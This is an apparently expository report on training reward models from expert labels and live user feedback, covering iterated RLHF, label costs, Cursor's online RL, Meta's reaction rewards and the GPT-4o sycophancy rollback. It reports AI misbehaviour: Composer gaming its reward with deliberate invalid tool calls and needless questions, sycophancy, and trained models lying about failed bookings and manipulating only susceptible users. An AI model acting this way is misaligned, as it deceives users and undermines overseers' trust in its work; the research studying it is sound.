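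The developer can then break the overlap down by task type. If the model matches the lawyers on client emails about as often as the lawyers match one another, it can label the emails. If it does much worse on indemnity clauses, the lawyers should label those. The developer can use the same test to find which types of task trained non-experts can label well enough.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget between correct answers supplied by people and people's preferences between AI outputs. Its method learns which to collect so that the final estimate varies as little as possible. It is designed for estimating quantities such as averages, so it would suit measuring a judge's bias better than training a reward model.

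Collecting more labels or carefully selecting which outputs to label may not help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a smaller verified set brought almost no improvement, while filtered pairs kept helping. Ye and Benton tried sending the expert the outputs that their automated grader scored least consistently, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method worked better than picking outputs at random, although they used only a handful of examples at a time to write the grader's instructions. A random sample is a sensible default until a pilot shows that another rule does better, and it is needed anyway to estimate bias.

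### Signs that the labels have gone stale

The clearest sign of over-optimization is that experts' grades of new rollouts fall while the reward model's scores keep rising. In one set of experiments, Ye and Benton checked for this every 50 training steps, using 100 new grades from the strong language model that stood in for their expert. At $125 an hour and the pace at which the lawyers graded with a rubric, each check would cost $985. InstructGPT's run lasted 500 steps, so checking it every 50 steps would have cost $9,850.

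The peak is hard to predict from earlier runs. When Ye and Benton trained against an uncorrected grader, over-optimisation set in within a few hundred steps, but the point varied a good deal between runs, and the over-optimisation was hard to reverse. Saving a copy of the policy at each check is therefore worthwhile, so that training can go back to the last good one.

A reward model can also become less accurate at ranking the rollouts within a group before average quality falls. Ye and Benton measured this with the correlation between the advantages computed from the expert's grades and those computed from the automated grades. A correlation near 1 means that both sets of grades train the policy in nearly the same way. Their measurement took 800 to 960 expert grades, or roughly $8,000 to $9,500 at the lawyers' rate, so a developer might do it only when a cheaper check gives a worrying result.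 A reasonable correlation isn't a guarantee either, since some graders that had one still led to over-optimisation quickly.

Some warning signs can be checked for free. Answers may grow steadily longer or start to open the same way, and the KL divergence may pass the point where earlier runs peaked. The reward model's scores may also bunch near the top of the scale, as happened in the later rounds of one of Ye and Benton's runs. GRPO then magnifies the small remaining differences, so the policy learns largely from the reward model's noise.

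## Correcting the reward with fresh expert labels during training

Developers can correct a stale reward model by pausing the run and having experts judge the policy's current outputs. Researchers call the repeated process iterated or online RLHF, and each round has four parts.

1. The policy trains against a proxy reward, which can be a reward model or an LLM judge.
2. Training stops, either after a set number of steps or when a small sample of expert grades starts to fall.
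3. Experts judge a batch of the current policy's rollouts.
4. The developer updates the proxy with those judgements, and training continues.

Direct grading makes every training step wait for experts. Here they work in a few large batches, and the proxy grades everything in between.

### Early versions of the loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using a loop in which the policy acted, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People saw less than 1 per cent of what the policy did. The researchers found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting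 flaws in the learned reward.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic applied the method to chat assistants. Crowd workers talked to the latest models and chose between pairs of replies. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the new choices to the old ones, trained new reward models and used those to train new policies. They gave the crowd workers several versions at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, and a single version would have given too narrow a sample.

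Bai and colleagues tested whether reward models improve in this loop only because they get more data. They compared two policies whose reward models had learned from equally large datasets. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of replies from early models. The other held about 15,000 from each of three sources: the early models, models whose best replies a reward model had selected, and models trained in the loop. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so the fresh labels helped more than the same number of older ones.

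Fresh labels are also harder to predict. The final reward model matched the crowd workers on 74 per cent of test comparisons from the early models but only 67 per cent of those from models trained in the loop. Better replies are harder to tell apart, so later rounds may need more careful graders than the first.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. Replacing crowd workers with lawyers or doctors would make it much more expensive, unless each round needed far fewer labels.

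### Two tasks and a stand-in expert

Ye and Benton tested how few expert judgements the loop needs. In one setting, a small open model wrote 1,000-word stories. In the other, the smallest model in Anthropic's then-current generation wrote experiment plans for real proposals in AI alignment research. A much stronger model stood in for the expert, writing a detailed critique of each rollout before scoring it out of 100. The proxy grader and the policy started as the same model.

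| | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and proxy grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 | about 300 |
| Test prompts | 150 | about 60 |
| Gain from training directly on expert scores | 39 points | 18 points |

Direct training on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded rollouts. The gain it produced is the yardstick for everything else. For each cheaper method, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

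PGR = (score with the method − score before training) / (score with direct expert grading − score before training)

For stories, a PGR of 100 per cent means a rise of 39 points, and 35 per cent means a rise of about 14. The measure depends partly on judgement, because the policy's output lost its variety when direct training went on for too long, and Ye and Benton chose the cut-off by hand.

They also measured how much a developer could gain without updating the grader. They gave the proxy the expert's grading instructions and stopped training when the expert's scores began to fall. This recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans. Another cheap method leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and uses the expert's feedback to rewrite the policy's instructions. With hundreds to thousands of expert grades, it recovered none of the gap for stories and 25 per cent for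 plans.

### Rewriting the grader's instructions

The simplest way to update an LLM judge is to change its prompt. At each update, a strong model wrote 20 candidate rubrics for stories, or 10 for plans. It based each rubric on ten rollouts that both the expert and the proxy had graded. Ye and Benton kept the three rubrics that brought the proxy's advantages closest to the expert's, and averaged the resulting grades. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 new expert grades and continued training unless their average had fallen by at least a standard deviation.

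A rough calculation explains why they selected rubrics by agreement on advantages. Suppose a training step changes each rollout's probability in proportion to the advantage the proxy gives it. The expert's average score then changes by about

η × mean(expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the step. Take four plans that the expert scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A proxy that agrees completely gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the mean product is 0.212. If the proxy confuses the best plan with one of the middling ones, the mean product is 0.106, so training should still help, but half as fast.

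In practice, such estimates were too optimistic and often predicted gains while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect this is because some failures, such as incoherence or very long answers, cause a sudden collapse.

For stories, rubric updates recovered up to 35 per cent of the gap with about 3,000 expert grades, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. For plans, they recovered about 35 per cent with 30 times fewer grades than direct training, which is disappointing because the original instructions had done at least as well without any updates. Later updates added little in both settings.

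Most of the 3,000 grades were used to choose between rubrics and to check for over-optimisation, and never informed a rubric. A developer could save a lot of expert time by checking less, but would be more likely to train past the peak.

Putting examples of the expert's grading into the prompt generally worked worse than a rubric. Giving the proxy different examples for each story topic recovered about 35 per cent of the gap with around 5,000 grades, but it brought no improvement for plans.

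### Fine-tuning the grader

Changing the proxy's parameters worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's entire written assessment, including the critique, the discussion of what score to give and the score. At fixed intervals during training, they paused to collect new assessments of the current policy's work and trained the proxy again.

| Setting and budget | Labels in first batch | Labels in each later batch | Training steps between batches | Gap recovered |
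|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The heavy budget for stories used 3 times fewer labels than direct training, and the ultra-light one used up to 20 times fewer. For plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer labels. The lighter story runs fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Different settings might have prevented this, so the lighter budgets may have had enough labels.

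The first batch of assessments needs to be large. Fine-tuning on a small number of them made the proxy agree less with the expert than it had with instructions alone. Agreement improved only with more assessments and several passes through them. A developer who can afford only a few hundred labels may do better to put them in a prompt.

Collecting expert labels at fixed intervals requires no separate monitoring, since each new batch shows what the expert thinks of the current policy. But the policy can go several hundred steps in the wrong direction before anyone notices. Ye and Benton found their fine-tuned graders robust enough for fixed intervals, and reasonable changes to the interval made little difference.

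They also tried restarting the policy from the beginning with the grader from each round. Training against the first grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, could not recover the full gap, but training against the second or third could. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps. The later graders had also learned from more labels, so this test alone can't show whether they did better because their labels were fresher or because they had more of them. Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets suggests that freshness matters.

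Restarting the policy takes more compute but no extra expert time, and it removes bad behaviour the policy learned from earlier graders. Old labels are usually worth keeping. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) predicts less over-optimisation when the reward model is trained on every earlier batch of labels, and also discusses sampling from each batch to keep training time constant.

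The benefit of repeated updates was less clear for plans. Over-optimisation began more suddenly, and later rounds often barely improved the grader's agreement with the expert. Much of the success with plans may have come from the first batch.

### Written feedback and bare scores

In another test on stories, Ye and Benton discarded the expert's critiques and trained a grader to predict only the scores. This grader was trained on as many labels as the heavy budget allowed, but over-optimisation still began within 200 steps in every round. Each update sharply improved the grader's agreement with the expert, but that agreement fell again as the policy trained. Graders trained on the critiques lasted much longer before over-optimisation began.

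One likely reason is that many rules can explain the same scores. If the expert gives one story 71 and another 58, a grader might learn to reward length or opening with dialogue, and the policy can exploit either rule. If the expert writes in a critique that the second story's ending contradicts its opening, the grader has a reason that also applies to stories unlike these two.

However, the score-only grader also gave its score without first writing an assessment, so the experiment changed both how the grader worked and what it learned from. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that answered immediately trained better story-writing policies than judges that reasoned first. Their judges had learned from choices without explanations, so the reasoning was not modelled on an expert's. Both results would make sense if learning from an expert's reasons helps, though neither experiment isolated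 the effect of those reasons.

The expert may not need to give scores. Ye and Benton gave the proxy a story and the expert's critique, and had it write its own assessment. They removed assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80 per cent of the gap on the ultra-light budget, whether or not the proxy had also seen the expert's score. Human experts could then write comments without agreeing on what a score of 60 means.

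### What the labels would cost

A useful critique takes longer to write than a score. If each critique takes half an hour at $125 an hour, 3,000 labels cost $187,500 and 100,000 cost $6.25 million. But for stories, the 3,000 labels in the rubric run recovered only about a third of the gap, so a developer who wants most of the benefit would save less.

The table gives approximate totals for stories. The ratios that Ye and Benton report imply about 150,000 grades for direct training. These ratios are also consistent with three updates after the first batch in the heavy and ultra-light runs.

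| Method for stories | Labels | Gap recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric updates | 3,000 | up to 35% | $187,500 |
| Fine-tuning, ultra-light | 7,500 | about 80% | $469,000 |
| Fine-tuning, heavy | 50,000 | 100% | $3.1 million |
| Direct expert grading | 150,000 | 100% | $9.4 million |

Moving from rubrics to ultra-light fine-tuning costs about $281,000 more and more than doubles the gain. Closing the last fifth of the gap costs another $2.7 million. Trying to fix the unstable training first would be sensible, since that needs no extra labels.

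Training also stops only three times to wait for labels, whereas direct grading would make it wait at each of roughly 2,300 steps. If 32 experts share the ultra-light labels, the first batch takes them about six working days and each later batch about three.

### Would it work with human experts?

The stand-in expert was a single model that wrote a full critique every time. Its scores were noisy, but experts who disagree on principle, like the psychiatrists, would be harder to imitate. The developer would need to label each critique with the approach behind it, or train a separate grader for each approach.

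Opus supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a PGR of 100 per cent means that Opus rated the policy's work as highly as that of a directly trained policy. Ye and Benton did not ask people to read the stories or run the planned experiments. If the directly trained policy exploited a weakness in Opus's judgement, a policy trained against an imitation of Opus could exploit it too and still reach a PGR of 100 per cent.

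For plans, the expert and the proxy were both Claude models, and their shared tendencies may have made the expert easier to imitate. This could partly explain why plans needed fewer labels than stories for full recovery, although Haiku is also more capable than Qwen3-8B.

The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Results varied noticeably between runs that used the same data but different random seeds, though less than they differed between the main methods. The advantage of fine-tuning over rubrics is large enough to take seriously. The exact savings are less certain, and a developer budgeting for legal drafting should not assume that 20 times fewer labels will be enough.

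### Choosing which rollouts experts see

Neither of the two rules that Ye and Benton tried for selecting rollouts beat random choice, though careful selection would seem to matter when experts can judge only a few thousand. One rule selected rollouts with inconsistent proxy grades, and the other selected those where the proxy disagreed with the expert. The second would save no grading time anyway, because the expert has to score the whole pool of about 100 rollouts first.

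Agreement with the expert differed more between two prompts built from the same rollouts than between the averages for the different rules. But this test covered only prompts, and the researchers didn't train policies to see whether selection affected the final result.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies using DPO with fresh comparisons from automated judges. Their selection method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in implied reward. It brought no consistent gain over random choice and made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. However, it helped prevent collapse in one small model. Under two of the judges, that model's average accuracy on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with random pairs but hardly changed with selected ones. The researchers tested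 only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a much larger benefit in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their 9-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer, and the algorithm requested a choice for the pair on which those predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. At $4 per choice, the lawyers' rate used earlier, that would cut the cost from $800,000 to under $80,000.

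Selection was only part of the reason. The algorithm also updated the reward model and policy after every 64 choices, and added a small positive constant to each training signal to stop performance from collapsing. Twenty thousand choices make about 310 such batches, so human experts would have to be available throughout the run. In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.

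One of their examples shows how selection can help with comparisons. The task was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least predicted uncertainty was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". An expert's choice between the first pair would teach the reward model almost nothing about the right answer. A critique of a single story is less likely to be wasted, because even a typical story has faults to describe. This may be why random selection was good enough for Ye and Benton.

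Choosing the most uncertain pair can also make performance worse, as Christiano and colleagues found on some tasks when they used a similar rule in 2017. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues compared several selection rules on answers from 30 models, with a language model supplying the labels. They then trained a model on the selected pairs with DPO.

| How the researchers chose pairs | Average gain on four tests (scale 0 to 1) |
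|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 |
| Large predicted difference in quality (two methods) | 0.120 and 0.127 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the last two methods produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs. For training a reward model, though, uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a large difference in quality gives DPO a clearer signal than a small difference between two good answers.

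It is doubtful whether experts should label those pairs. The method works best when one answer is plainly better, but a trained non-expert or a language model can often identify the better answer, so experts add the least there. Rollouts from a single policy are also more alike than answers from 30 different models, so fewer pairs will have large differences.

Selection seems most promising when the budget is small and experts compare outputs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random pairs are often redundant when labels are scarce, and that adaptive selection then brings significant gains. A developer can start by removing pairs with nearly the same content, which doesn't require uncertainty estimates. The expert grades used to monitor training should still come from a random sample, because a sample of difficult rollouts would make the policy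 look worse than it is.

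## Learning from the people who use the model

A developer who can't keep experts on call throughout a training run may already have customers judging the model's output all day. They accept its suggestions, rewrite its drafts, repeat a question or complain. These reactions come from real work and concern the current model. But customers react to get something done, so the developer has to infer the output's quality from their reactions.

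### Turning a reaction into a reward

Few users rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts the share who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1 to 3 per cent. The paper studies mouse movements and eye tracking as extra signals, using 1,336 conversations with 59 crowd workers. Developers mostly rely on simpler signals from what people do as they use the model, each of which can have more than one cause.

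| Signal | How it can become a reward | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji | Label of 1 or 0 for training a reward model | The user liked the tone |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Fixed positive or negative reward | The user accepted it as a starting point and rewrote it |
| Edit | Share of the model's text that survives | The user's plans changed |
| Retry | Negative label for the first answer | The user wanted a second option |
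| Follow-up message | Label for satisfaction, or instructions for a better answer | The user added something the model could not have known |
| Continued conversation | Label of 1 if the user replies within ten minutes | The first answer failed |

GRPO compares several rollouts for the same task, but a user normally sees only one answer. A developer can work around this by giving each reaction a fixed value, with zero if the user does nothing. The developer can also train a reward model on many users' reactions and use it to grade whole groups of rollouts that no user sees. If a user explains what was wrong with an answer, a language model can write a corrected version, and the developer can use DPO to train the policy on the pair.

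### Cursor's code models

Cursor, a code editor, uses fixed values to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

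0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The algorithm needs users' reactions to the current policy, so Cursor releases a new version before each training step. Releasing it and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

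The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70. So the main benefit was probably fewer interruptions. Jain gives no measure of whether the accepted code was any better.

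Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are modest relative changes, and the report gives no margins of error.

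Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated the reward. Cursor initially discarded sessions that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

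Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for obvious failures, but Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, so users' reactions alone had not corrected the problem.

### Learning from what users write next

Users retry a request with feedback much more often than they praise a response. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5 per cent of user messages retried a request and included some feedback, while only 1.25 per cent gave positive feedback. After the fifth turn, the share of retries with feedback was 83 per cent.

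The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite its answer in light of each such message. They then used DPO, along with a summary of the user's habits drawn from past conversations, to train the model to prefer the rewrite. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the original 72.6 per cent of the time.

Most of the gain depended on filtering. The model's win rate in an automated test rose by 23.4 percentage points when the researchers used a reward model to discard poor rewrites, but by only 2.5 points when they used every rewrite. The same amount of data also worked better when it came from 1,268 users than when it came from ten. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so some complaints may not have fitted the answers they were paired with.

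A reward model may also filter out the most useful corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted an error into each of 2,000 answers, for example by reversing cause and effect. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback.

| Model revising the answer | Errors fixed without feedback | With feedback |
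|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model to choose between the two revisions. It picked the corrected one only 54.6 per cent of the time for Gemini's answers, and 34 per cent of the time for complaints from real conversations. The second result is less reliable because the automated check for whether a revision had dealt with a real complaint agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the deliberate errors).

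A developer who filters rewrites with a general-purpose judge could therefore lose corrections that only the user could supply. Showing the judge the user's complaint would probably help. The judge should also decide whether the complaint applies to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an automated check, which was usually right, and found that only 47.9 per cent of the feedback in the real conversations did. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful for answering that person, but a model trained on it might start leaving cheese out of everyone's pasta recipes.

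Another method, from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), doesn't need a rewrite. It compares the probability the model assigns to each token of its original answer before and after the user's reply is added to the context. This comparison gives each token its own advantage. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects, the extra words become less probable once the objection is in the context, so training discourages those tokens in particular.

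### Who judges, and when

Comparisons of users with experts often mix up who judges and when they judge. Offline expert labels differ from live user feedback in both respects, but experts can also give live feedback and users can label offline.

| | Before deployment | During deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Lawyers compare drafts by an earlier model | Lawyers review a sample of drafts written for real clients |
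| User | Volunteers try a test version | Clients accept, edit or reject drafts |

If a model trained on live feedback beats one trained on offline expert labels, the reason may be that users knew better what they wanted, or that their judgements were more recent. Cursor's results don't separate these explanations. Many of its users are also experts, since they are professional programmers who know their own code better than a hired grader would.

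One test at Meta does isolate the effect of fresher prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of models that play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with prompts from conversations with the latest version and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the fresher prompts drew 10.6 per cent more activity from each active user.

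Live feedback can also become outdated if the developer trains a reward model on it and then doesn't update that model. The remaining differences depend mostly on who is judging and where.

| | Offline expert labels | Live user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Usually thousands, limited by the budget | Millions a day for the most popular products |
| Price | About $4 per choice at the lawyers' rate | Almost nothing per reaction, once the product has users |
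| Delay | Days or weeks, before training starts | Seconds for a line of code, perhaps years for a contract |
| Expertise | The developer can test for it | Varies, and the developer often doesn't know it |
| Who responds | Everyone the developer pays | Whoever feels strongly or has a moment to spare |
| What the rater can see | Whatever the developer provides, including the full transcript | The result and the user's own situation, but often not the agent's hidden steps |
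| Exposure to untested behaviour | Hired graders only | The public |
| Privacy | The developer can use invented or licensed material | Judgements are attached to private conversations and documents |

User feedback can rank two versions of a model in the wrong order because only some users respond. Suppose version A satisfies 80 per cent of users and version B only 60 per cent, but B is warmer, so its satisfied users click the heart 2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for A's. A then gets hearts on 0.8 per cent of its answers and B on 1.2 per cent, and collecting feedback from more users would not change this. Some users also deliberately rate harmful answers highly, which a developer can largely prevent when the graders are hired experts.

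Privacy protection can remove information that the developer needs. Meta automatically checks conversations for identifying details before it passes them to annotators or uses them in training. This probably removes little useful information from casual chat. But a lawyer's rejection of a draft clause is much less informative without the names, sums and earlier correspondence that explain it, and her client may not have agreed to let anyone train on those details.

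### Meta's experiments with reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they argue that paid annotators following guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

Hearts appear on about 0.1 per cent of messages. The training data had a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, so Meta would have needed roughly 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. A specialist product with 10,000 messages a day and the same rate of reactions would take 27 years to collect as many. For such a product, paying experts $400,000 for 100,000 choices would be faster.

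The reward model was good at predicting how popular a new chatbot would be. Across ten versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. The researchers then trained three policies with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements. Two of the policies also had a reward for predicted hearts. Meta tested each policy on at least a million prompts from real users.

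| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is uncertain even with a million prompts in each group, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent.

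People often give a heart when they end a friendly conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policies learned to say goodbye too early. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one example a policy answered a greeting with a farewell. The reward model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

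Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. This is only a correlation, so a model that gets more hearts by saying goodbye won't necessarily keep more users. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

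*CharacterFlywheel* relied less on users' reactions. Its main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues found only two of the user signals they tried reliable enough to keep: a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes. They used these to select training examples, and they consider how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

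The team released eight versions after the public launch, and seven increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced activity per active user by 2.9 per cent. A reward model trained on preferences over users' conversations chose version 12's answers over the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, chose them only 43.7 per cent of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a sign of over-optimisation.

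Comparing two reward models is useful for any developer because it can reveal a problem before release. The final test is less useful outside entertainment, because people can engage more without benefiting more. Someone may spend longer with an artificial character because the conversation is rewarding, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. The model also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

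OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This early assessment wasn't based on retraining the model without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

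Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the model.

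The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn higher ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The experts provided more independent evidence, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results were good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release and announce even small updates. It also planned to base feedback more on long-term satisfaction. This is sensible but difficult, because Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether users come back are much harder to predict from a single answer.

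### Learning which users to manipulate

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it, but a model that flattered only the few users who rewarded flattery would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' ratings could produce such a model.

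The researchers used simulated users because trying this on real people would have been unethical. A small Llama model with safety training talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from good and bad examples without pairing them. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

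| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the harmful choice | To leave out the risks |
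| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and appropriate answers to everyone else. The background notes for the susceptible users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained without those descriptions.

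Such a small group is enough because a policy earns the most reward by adapting to each user. Suppose every user gives a reward of 1 for the kind of answer they like and 0 for the other kind. A policy that always gives good advice averages 0.98, and one that always encourages harm averages 0.02. A policy that can tell the users apart and give each the kind of answer they like averages 1, so training favours it over both.

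The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved the model's results on safety tests but reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and more often tried to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to recognise as deception.

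Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the manipulative models, and none when 2 per cent of users were susceptible. These tests contain few of the cues that trigger manipulation, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. A random sample may not be enough, because at that 2 per cent rate, 100 conversations would include two with susceptible users on average, and none about 13 per cent of the time.

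The experiment shows what training can do when such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they concede that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Models can also learn to mislead hired graders, but a model usually has no information about the grader who will score its answer, so it has to find something that works on most graders. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which lets the model tailor its manipulation to each of them.

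### When a user's reaction is good evidence

A programmer who accepts a code completion usually knows what she was about to type. She can read the suggestion in a few seconds, and if it is wrong she will have to fix it. Her decision is therefore good evidence that the suggestion matched her intention. If the code stays in the program, that is better evidence, because by then she has probably run it. Neither signal shows that the code is secure, since a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

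The same applies to other work. A manager who edits a draft email knows the recipient and the facts, so her changes are worth learning from. A traveller's thanks are weak evidence that a booking succeeded until the airline confirms it, so the reward should wait until then.

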